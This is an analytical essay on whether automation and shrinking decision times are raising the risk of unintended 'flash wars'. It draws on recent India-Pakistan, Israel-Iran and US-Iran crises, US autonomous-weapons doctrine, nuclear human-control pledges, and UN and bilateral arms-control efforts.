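Gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. A week later Prime Minister Narendra Modi gave his commanders freedom to choose targets and timing, which delegated those decisions in advance to people rather than machines. Indian forces hit nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir early on 7 May, and the two air forces fought that night. Both sides then sent drones across the border, and India reported 300 to 400 Pakistani drones in a single night. Early on 10 May India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, including Nur Khan near the army's headquarters, and Pakistan hit back within hours. A ceasefire began that afternoon, about 88 hours after the first strike.

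Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the BrahMos heading for Nur Khan carried a nuclear warhead. This is the most alarming decision time any official has given for a recent crisis. However, a BrahMos covers roughly a kilometre a second, so a shot from 300 kilometres away takes about five minutes. Sanaullah must either have meant only the last part of the flight, perhaps what remained after radar crews had recognised the missile, or have been dramatising for a television audience.

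Pakistan's reply was also less hurried than those seconds suggest. Its prime minister said the armed forces had already planned an attack for 4:30 that morning and the Indian missiles arrived first, so the short warning did not cause Pakistan's attack. General Sahir Shamshad Mirza, then Pakistan's top military officer, told Reuters that a future crisis would leave outside powers much less time to step in. He had an interest in saying so, since Pakistan welcomes foreign mediation and India rejects it. But the fighting did spread from disputed territory to major air bases in four days.

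A month later Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders. Israeli agents used drones they had smuggled into Iran to attack air defences and launchers. Iran replied with drones within hours and ballistic missiles that evening, and it fired more than 500 missiles in 12 days. Each took about 12 minutes to reach Israel, where software calculated its path and helped people choose interceptors.

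Interceptors met missiles too fast for any person to follow, but governments widened or limited the war at their own pace. Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia allied with Iran, stayed out, according to CSIS's *Iran's War Strategy*. Trump announced on 19 June that he would decide within two weeks whether to join, and American bombers struck two days later. Iran waited until 23 June to fire at an American base in Qatar, gave notice first, and killed nobody. The ceasefire began the next day. Iran gave up surprise so that its reply would not be misread. An automatic response could do the same only if someone had programmed it to.

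### The opening of the war on Iran

The 2026 war began on 28 February, during nuclear talks, and an early strike killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks*. Iran had hours to prepare for an attack that its opponents had spent years preparing.

Iran began firing at its neighbours almost at once. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* reports that 137 missiles and 209 drones were fired at the United Arab Emirates alone on the first day. Strikes also reached Oman, which had been mediating between Tehran and Washington. Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, said on 1 March that "what happened in Oman was not our choice". He explained that military units were isolated and following general instructions given before the attack, according to Arab Times' *Iran’s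 military units are acting independently* (2026).

Iran had designed its forces to fight under decentralised command, a system known as mosaic defence. The Soufan Center (2026) traces it to 2005, when the Revolutionary Guard announced a restructuring that led to 31 separate commands. According to CAPSS (2026), an Indian air-power institute, each command has its own intelligence service, missiles and drones, and has advance authority to act without orders from Tehran.

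Araghchi had an obvious reason to disown the attack on Oman, and Middle East Forum, an American advocacy group hostile to Tehran, argues that such a large and well-coordinated salvo must have followed a plan. Both accounts could be true. Local commanders who carried out a prepared plan without asking anybody would produce a coordinated salvo on the first day and an unwanted strike on a mediator soon after. If Araghchi told the truth, the strike on Oman is the clearest case of accidental escalation since 2019, because nobody in Tehran intended it. Officers with delegated authority would have made the mistake, and it would not have required autonomous weapons. The strike would also fit the theoretical worry that leaders who expect to lose their command system will delegate authority in advance.

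Three American F-15E fighters went down in Kuwait at 7:03 a.m. local time on 2 March. All six aviators ejected safely. CENTCOM's statement that day, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which suggested a repeat of earlier Patriot friendly-fire incidents. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* soon reported that people familiar with the case suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter instead. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single jet had shot down all three.

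If so, a pilot made the decision, and he had ways to check the aircraft's identity. A former American fighter pilot told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the procedure is to query the other aircraft's identification code and, if that fails, to inspect it visually. But an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before, and Kuwaiti forces were on edge. Three Iranian airmen later claimed on state television that they had caused the confusion by attacking an American camp with two F-5 jets (Binnie 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). They had reason to exaggerate, though CENTCOM's statement also mentions attacks by Iranian aircraft. The case should not be counted as a failure of automation, at least until an inquiry reveals more. It did not widen the war, since the United States had no reason to retaliate against an ally.

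The later steps were mostly deliberate. Hezbollah attacked Israel on 2 March, after staying out of the war the year before. American forces bombed Kharg Island, Iran's main oil terminal, possibly in response to Iranian attempts to mine the Strait of Hormuz. On 21 March Trump threatened to destroy Iran's power plants unless it opened the strait within 48 hours, and Iran threatened the region's energy infrastructure in return, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Evening Special Report, March 22, 2026* (2026). Trump chose the two-day limit, which left little time for diplomacy.

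### Trading blows around Hormuz

A partial ceasefire followed in April, but some strikes resumed within weeks. On 27 June, an Iranian drone hit a tanker. American forces then struck drone stores, radars and coastal surveillance sites, and hours later Iranian forces attacked American facilities, causing no reported American casualties. *Iran Claims Sole Control Of Hormuz Strait As Truce Frays* describes the American strikes as an explicit response to the attack on shipping.

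By December this had become routine. Jonathan Schroden, an analyst at CNA, called it "a fairly consistent tit-for-tat pattern", and an American official said that US forces intercepted about a dozen Iranian missiles or drones every day. Both remarks come from Radio Free Europe's reporting, as summarised in Infokava's *US F-16 goes down near the Strait of Hormuz*. In the worked example of a cascade, this looks like a k close to 1, where each reply is about as large as the last. The two sides have exchanged fire for months, using many partly automated weapons, without returning to the full-scale war of March, so each side is evidently choosing how strongly to respond.

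On 4 December an American F-16 went down off the coast of Oman, and a drone boat picked up the pilot. The Washington Post cited an official who thought an Iranian missile had probably brought it down. Stephen's *Iranian missile or friendly fire?* recounts that Iran's Mehr news agency claimed that Iran had shot the jet down, then withdrew the claim. By the next day Iran's military command said that another American F-16 had fired by mistake. People familiar with the first American review told Gordon much the same, though the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had not ruled out other explanations. CENTCOM had announced no finding by 6 December.

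The most likely explanation had reversed within about a day. Had Washington responded on the first evening, as it might have after the Apache incident, it could have bombed Iran for an American pilot's error. Officials said it was too early to decide on a response, and the pilot's quick rescue made waiting easier. The incident is probably the best recent example of why decision time matters. Nobody has disclosed what part automated identification played in the shot, so it can't yet count as a case of an operator being misled by automation.

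### Do crises move faster than they did?

The International Crisis Behavior project, the best-known count of crises by political scientists, lists around 500 since 1918. It defines a crisis as a situation in which leaders perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond, and a raised chance of fighting. For each government, it records the number of days between the trigger and the main response.

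The project's data are close to what a test of flash war needs, but they come out years behind events. Recent releases stop around 2021, so they miss most of the cases above. The data also measure time in days, so the figures would hardly change if governments began to reply in ten minutes instead of ten hours. The other standard collection, the Militarized Interstate Disputes data, ends in 2014, so neither collection can show a trend since 2019.

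A rough substitute is to compare how long the same government took to answer similar provocations.

| Government | Provocation | Military reply | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Attack at Uri, September 2016 | Raids into Pakistani-run Kashmir | 11 days |
| India | Bombing at Pulwama, February 2019 | Air strike at Balakot | 12 days |
| India | Attack at Pahalgam, April 2025 | Strikes on nine sites | 15 days |
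| Iran | Killing of Soleimani, January 2020 | Missiles at bases in Iraq | 5 days |
| Iran | Strike on its consulate in Damascus, April 2024 | Drones and missiles at Israel | 12 days |
| Iran | Killing of Hezbollah's leader, September 2024 | Missiles at Israel | 4 days |
| Iran | Israeli attack, June 2025 | Drones, then missiles | Hours |
| Iran | American and Israeli attack, February 2026 | Missiles and drones across the region | Hours |

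India has become slightly slower to strike. Iran has become much faster, but the provocations it responded to differed in kind. In 2025 and 2026 its enemies opened a war by hitting its commanders and launchers, and a government under that kind of attack has fewer missiles left to fire the longer it waits. Faster targeting by the attackers may well have added to the pressure to fire quickly. The Iranian figures therefore fit the argument that leaders who fear losing quickly will shoot sooner. They do not show that software sped up a crisis that began with a small incident, and eight intervals from two governments are too few to support a general claim.

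### What a record without flash wars can prove

No known conflict since 2019 has been a flash war. How reassuring this is depends on how many crises could have become one. If each crisis independently has the same probability q of becoming a flash war, the chance that none of n crises does is (1 − q)^n. For 20 crises, this chance is 5 percent when q is about 14 percent, so 20 crises without a flash war rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only a risk above about 14 percent per crisis.

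| Crises without a flash war | Highest risk per crisis still compatible with the record |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The true risk could be a hundred times smaller than this upper limit, and the record would look the same. If the risk were 2 percent per crisis, which most people would find frightening in a confrontation between nuclear powers, there would still be a two-in-three chance of 20 crises passing without a flash war.

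Fewer of these crises count as evidence than it appears, too. Almost none of them test claim A, a cascade between machines, because machines on both sides never clearly had the authority it requires, beyond short-range and missile defence. More of them test claim B, that people still decide but have too little time, because leaders or operators faced short warnings. The cases also aren't really independent, because India and Pakistan appear more than once, and a government that has come through one crisis with a rival handles the next one differently.

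Counting flash wars could not show that the risk had grown. To detect a doubling of the risk from 1 to 2 percent per crisis, with the usual 80 percent chance of success, researchers would need about 2,300 crises before the change and as many after it. The Crisis Behavior project has found around 500 in a century. Near misses happen more often than wars, so they would be better to count if governments reported them.

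### Near misses that stay hidden

Governments admit to accidents mostly when they have to. Iran denied shooting down Flight 752 for three days, until foreign governments and videos made the denial untenable. India acknowledged its stray missile only after Pakistan had announced it. Petrov's decision stayed secret until the 1990s. A false alarm in a command post is easier to hide than a downed airliner, a missile in a foreign field or three jets falling over a city, because it leaves no wreckage for others to find, only a log held by people with careers and contracts to protect.

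Secrecy makes near misses look rarer and human checks look worse than they are. In a hypothetical set of 100 false alarms, crews catch 95 and fire on five. If outsiders learn of four of the shootings but only five of the catches, they will conclude that crews fire on 44 percent of false alarms (four of the nine they know about), when the real figure is 5 percent. Secrecy may also hide how often software, rather than a person, caught the error.

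The officers on boards of inquiry tend to avoid blaming senior procurement officials, so the causes they publish lean towards the crew. *Machine Failing* notes that the Navy's 153-page report on the Vincennes mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA, the company that built the combat system. Hawley saw the same tendency from the inside. In 1992, after hearing of close calls with Patriots in the Gulf War, he wrote a paper warning about automatic mode, but the Army didn't act on it. Twelve years later, a member of the team investigating the 2003 shootdowns told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

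## Doctrine and agreements on human judgment

Governments hide many near misses but publish some of the rules their forces are supposed to follow. These rules show what officials intend, or are at least willing to promise, about machines and the use of force, but they are weaker evidence of what soldiers do. Commanders reportedly bypassed their own system's warnings about old intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. Practice can also be more cautious than the rules. American policy allows autonomous weapons under certain conditions, but a Pentagon official said in 2026 that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

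A rule lowers the risk of a flash war only if it gives people more time or stops an exchange once it has begun. A rule that only states a principle may still be worth having, because principles influence what engineers build and how officers train, but it would help less in the middle of a crisis.

### The American directive

Ashton Carter, then US deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons in November 2012. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it aimed to limit failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The Pentagon reissued it in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). The official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core as unchanged. Breaking Defense reported that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart and a new working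 group but no major new limits.

The directive's central standard requires that commanders and operators of such weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when the weapons use force. It does not require a person to approve each shot. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, objected that officials might sometimes decide that the appropriate level was none. He preferred "meaningful human control", a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Under that standard, a person must know enough about the target and the weapon's effects to make a real decision, and pressing a button when a machine recommends it would not count.

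The argument for the American wording is that weapons differ in how much time they leave for a human decision. A sailor can't approve each shot against a salvo of missiles, but an officer can usually study a building before bombing it. People can also exercise judgment beforehand, by choosing where and for how long a weapon may operate. This defence is reasonable, but the wording leaves the Pentagon to decide how much judgment is enough.

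A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before troops receive it. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the head of research for the first approval and the head of acquisition for the second. They check the weapon's tests, legal review and safeguards against tampering, and whether programmers can correct it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. If its algorithms, targets or surroundings later change substantially, it needs a new review.

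Tests must also show that the weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This partly answers Scharre's point that enemies cannot test their software against each other, but testers still have to guess how the enemy's software will behave.

The directive requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. In the worked example of a cascade, this shortens T, the length of the exchange, without the enemy's cooperation. But the limit applies to each engagement separately, so a unit whose first drone runs out of time could launch another. The directive doesn't limit the total force used in a series of replies.

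The directive also never mentions escalation. It defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to hit. If two automated forces destroyed each other in a rapid exchange and every shot hit its intended target, none of those shots would count as an unintended engagement.

Breaking Defense also reported that, according to a Pentagon spokesperson in 2019, no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review, although the directive was almost seven years old. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or perhaps the categories let the Pentagon classify most candidates as not needing it. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers, in a provision that AGORA lists as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

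### Weapons that skip the senior review

Under the directive, whether a weapon needs the review depends on what it is meant to do.

| What the machine does | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Carries out cyber operations | No, the directive doesn't cover cyber tools |
| Intercepts attacks on a base or vessel with people on it, under supervision | No |
| Defends a deployed drone or uncrewed vessel, under supervision | No |
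| Steers itself into a target that a person has chosen | No, it counts as semi-autonomous |
| Searches an area and chooses its own targets | Yes, twice |

The terminal guidance on Ukrainian drones would normally fall into the semi-autonomous category. A drone that an operator sends to search an area for any tank would not, because choosing a general type of target doesn't count as selecting a target.

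In the worked example of a cascade, the danger was mainly in fighting where weapons arrive almost at once, such as cyber operations and short-range combat between drones or ships. The directive does not cover cyber tools, and it exempts many short-range defences from its strictest check. The exempt defences still need testing and ordinary approval, and a person must be able to stop them, but that person may not be able to do much during a large attack. If 40 missiles arrive within a minute, a supervisor has a second and a half for each and can judge only whether the system as a whole seems to be working.

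The exemption for defending crewed ships and bases is less dangerous than it sounds, because it covers systems that "intercept" an attack. A gun that shoots down incoming missiles doesn't fire at the ship that launched them, so it gives the other side nothing new to respond to. Such a system could still contribute to escalation if it mistook a crewed aircraft for a missile, as a Patriot battery did with a British Tornado in 2003. A system that automatically fired back at the launcher would not fit the exemption.

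The exemption for defending drones and uncrewed vessels is broader. It does not limit the machine to intercepting attacks, so it appears to cover a system that fires first at an approaching boat or aircraft it classifies as a threat. The targets must be equipment rather than people, but equipment such as a patrol boat can have people inside. If two navies sent uncrewed ships with such systems into the same strait, the situation would be close to the one Altmann and Sauer described. This exemption needs a limit on when a machine may fire first more than any other part of the directive does.

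Arms-control advocates have also been open to automatic defence. Sauer suggested in 2016 that a ban might exempt systems that protect human life by shooting only at incoming munitions. This exemption would not cover the defence of a drone with no one aboard.

### Rewriting the rules in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision schedule.

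The memorandum calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Officials could use the memorandum to justify either a looser or a stricter directive.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to warn against a hasty rewrite. Gallego (2026) argued that weaker tests could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also said an adversary might trick a hastily fielded American weapon into causing an incident on an ally's territory, so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. An adversary could use the same trick during a crisis, when the victim might mistake the incident for a deliberate attack.

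Just Security reported in late July that the update was still pending, and argued that the directive needed clearer definitions but not an overhaul. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. The 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules, though a newer one may have replaced it.

NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the Pentagon approved an unannounced revision of its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026, and that Bloomberg obtained the text. A new chapter on the future describes a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", or, in the terms used here, from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. According to the chapter, AI will shorten the sensor-to-shooter cycle, and the speed of future war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require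 the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The chapter also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. The revision includes new material on reducing civilian harm. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from a process lasting several years. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The chapter and the statement could both be accurate, because the chapter is about the future and the statement is about the present, but much depends on which decisions count as critical.

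### What the quarrel with Anthropic settled

Anthropic's terms for Claude ruled out fully autonomous weapons, and its dispute with the Pentagon was partly about who may set limits on military AI. In January 2026, the Pentagon ordered a new policy requiring companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

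The June memorandum turned the government's position into a general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. Under this policy, limits on autonomous weapons come from the law and the Pentagon's own rules, and suppliers cannot add stricter ones.

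The dispute over Anthropic's terms did not settle whether American forces should use fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had never banned them, and Breaking Defense noted in 2023 that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Anthropic's terms would have been stricter than the government's policy. The government excluded such terms just as it was rewriting the directive, which makes the directive's wording more important.

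### Has doctrine moved towards speed?

Officials use "speed" to describe how fast they buy weapons, strike targets and win wars. The evidence of change since 2019 differs greatly among the three.

The clearest change is in how fast the Pentagon wants to buy and field weapons. In January 2026, days after releasing an "AI First" strategy, Hegseth praised Elon Musk's method, which he summed up as "question every requirement, delete the dumb ones, and accelerate like hell" (quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*). His September memorandum on counter-drone defences told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews of these weapons should take no more than ten days, and that operators may receive a system under interim approval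 while the paperwork continues. The memorandum did not change the rules on when troops may fire.

Two days later Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The command is still only a proposal, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Its four-star commander would need Senate confirmation, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. The Army has already ordered faster fielding of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by fiscal year 2028. Internal guidance two months later set near-term deadlines for the command, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

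Buying weapons faster can indirectly affect the risk of flash war. Less testing leaves more faults, and a new weapon is most likely to surprise its operators in its first months of service. Fielding a system quickly can also reduce the risk if it replaces a worse one or if operators' experience leads to quick repairs.

The April doctrine is good evidence that planners also want to strike faster. In 2016 Robert Work described delegation by a rival as a problem the Pentagon had not fully figured out. The 2026 chapter treats such competition as a possible reason to adopt completely autonomous systems. This is the strongest documentary support for claim C, that competition pushes states to hand decisions to machines. But it is still a forecast, qualified by "may", and does not automatically lead to new delegation.

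No public American document gives machines authority to widen a war, for instance by attacking a country that has not yet joined it. Military rules already accounted for speed before 2019, since the Patriot's automatic mode and the Navy's rapid-firing defensive guns are decades old. American doctrine has moved towards faster procurement and faster strikes, but the documents contain little evidence that anyone intends to let machines decide how far a conflict goes.

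### Allies and rivals

British and NATO rules resemble the American standard more than campaigners would like. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares the wording. As of November 2024, Britain required "appropriate human oversight" and described its position as meaningful human control through human involvement suited to the context. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for appropriate judgment and care, and for clear human responsibility. All three standards rely on "appropriate" or a similar word, and none sets a minimum decision time.

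A rule with a specific number would be easier to check. For example, it could require an officer to have at least ten minutes and a second source of information before approving a strike on a building. Such a rule would directly address claim B, that people still decide but have too little time. Armed forces have reason to resist it, because an enemy who learned the rule could move its launchers before the ten minutes were up. A military could keep the number secret, but then outsiders would not know whether anyone followed it.

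Russia and Israel have joined the United States in opposing binding international rules. The Lowy Institute notes that Israel has long used the Harpy, an autonomous loitering drone, and that South Korea and India also have it. A government that makes and exports such a weapon has an interest in keeping it legal.

Ukraine, by contrast, was among the states that supported or were open to a new protocol on autonomous weapons, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Ukraine is under more military pressure to automate than almost any other country, so its position weakens the idea that such pressure always makes a government reject limits. But supporting a protocol commits Ukraine to little while Russia is certain to block it.

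### Who decides on nuclear weapons

In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper on responsible nuclear practice to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz lists the United States, Britain, France and China as having said they will not integrate AI into key nuclear decisions. He does not list Russia, which he describes as a large exception to the general reluctance to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms, because of its Poseidon torpedo and its talk of uncrewed bombers.

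These pledges are mainly aimed at preventing a machine from launching nuclear weapons by itself, the nuclear version of claim A. They don't give a president more time to decide. In the earlier example of a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive, the leader had 15 minutes to think, and would still have only 15 under a pledge that a human will decide. The pledges also don't stop software from producing the warning on which the human relies.

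The United States went further in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" presumably covers the staff who check whether a warning is real, so the promise would keep a human in the job that Petrov did. It doesn't ban AI from helping them, which seems sensible because faster detection could give the president several more minutes to decide.

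The 2022 wording comes from the previous administration. The June 2026 memorandum replaced Biden's 2024 directive on AI in national security, AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024). Its public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, though it provides for a classified annex that may cover them. Its emphasis on controllable AI and the chain of command is consistent with the 2022 wording. There is no public sign that Washington wants to automate a launch. In 2016 the general in charge of American nuclear bombers said he liked "the man in the loop" on the new B-21 bomber, and the Air Force decided against an uncrewed version to carry nuclear weapons.

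These promises are as hard to verify as any other rule about software. They may hold anyway, since leaders rarely want to give up control over nuclear weapons. A government that believed such a pledge would also have less reason to fear that a faulty computer might start a war. But states that feel vulnerable have the strongest motive to automate, and Russia, which has shown the most interest in doing so, is the one missing from Horowitz's list.

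### The Geneva talks

The UN's main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2016 Sauer wrote that the talks could produce a binding ban, partial restrictions, a voluntary code or nothing. At that time 14 countries wanted a ban. By 2026 about 100 wanted binding rules, and in October of that year 163 states backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly's First Committee that called for negotiations on an instrument.

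The convention decides by consensus, however, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Before its review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but had not decided whether it would be binding (Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026)). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal (Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). Diplomats said that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure (InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026)).

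On 21 November, the delegates gave the expert group two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. But the Brazilian ambassador said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*).

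This process will not slow any weapon until at least 2028. Even a strong treaty might do less about flash war than its supporters expect, because the talks have concentrated on protecting civilians and on accountability for unlawful killing. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that directly target people, but this would not stop the swarms in Altmann and Sauer's scenario, which would begin by shooting at each other.

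Two other Red Cross proposals would help more. A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons could cover swarms whose behaviour changes when they meet an enemy swarm, although states would have to agree on how to measure predictability. Restrictions on other autonomous weapons could limit how long and where they operate, which would shorten an exchange or keep hostile systems apart. Inspectors would struggle to enforce a rule about software, but satellites and patrols can often detect when a vessel crosses a geographic boundary.

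States that want binding rules could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Such a treaty would probably begin without the United States, Russia and Israel, whose automated forces are among the most likely to face hostile automated forces. It could still put pressure on them by making autonomous weapons less acceptable, and it could stop suppliers in member states from selling them parts. I expect that pressure to be weak against a weapon that armies consider decisive.

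### Talking about accidents

Voluntary measures have spread more quickly than binding ones. Sixty countries have endorsed the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States sponsored. The international REAIM summits on responsible military AI have also relied on voluntary commitments. Horowitz sees the declaration as a confidence-building measure, a tool that Cold War rivals developed to reduce the risk of accidental and inadvertent war. The declaration has begun to establish shared norms, but it provides no way to stop an exchange of fire.

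Horowitz proposes a more practical step, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement. It is modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies accepted rules for dangerous encounters and regular meetings to discuss them. Under the proposed agreement, states would share information about deploying military systems that use machine learning. Horowitz thinks the United States and China could build on their existing talks about incidents at sea.

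An example shows how this might help. Suppose leaders think there is a 5 percent chance that a rival is about to attack. Then one of the rival's uncrewed ships fires on theirs, and they consider such a shot ten times as likely if an attack is coming as if one isn't. Their estimate rises to about 34 percent. If the rival had told them earlier that its uncrewed ships sometimes misfire, they might consider the shot only three times as likely, and their estimate would rise to about 14 percent. If being hit first would be four times as bad as an unnecessary war, the first-strike formula gives a threshold for striking of 20 percent, so the earlier explanation would keep them below it.

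This benefit doesn't require anyone to talk during the incident, which helps when there are only minutes to respond. But a rival could report many misfires in peacetime and then use them as cover for a real attack. Governments would also have to reveal where their systems fail, which would be useful to enemies.

Information about how the systems are set to behave might be just as useful. The Lowy Institute recounts a thought experiment of Horowitz's in which the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 are programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that crosses the line. The threat might deter a crossing if Moscow believed it, but if Moscow took it for a bluff, a Soviet captain could start a war that neither government wanted. Naval officers could explain such rules to each other at a regular meeting, although they would have the same difficulty proving that the rules were real.

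In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel can give officials more time only if they use it before the other side acts. In 2022 an Indian missile flew for about seven minutes before landing in Pakistan, and India took two days to acknowledge it. A hotline would have been little use during the flight unless Indian officers had called at once, but a call within an hour would have removed most of the doubt that followed.

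For a crisis channel to work against a faster exchange of fire, both governments would have to agree in advance on what counts as an incident. Each would need an officer on duty who could admit that an incident was its own side's mistake, even before an investigation was complete, and standing orders to hold fire for a set time after such a call. This pause would allow the channel to interrupt escalation, but it is also the hardest commitment to obtain, because a side that held fire would be trusting its rival's word when being deceived would be most dangerous.
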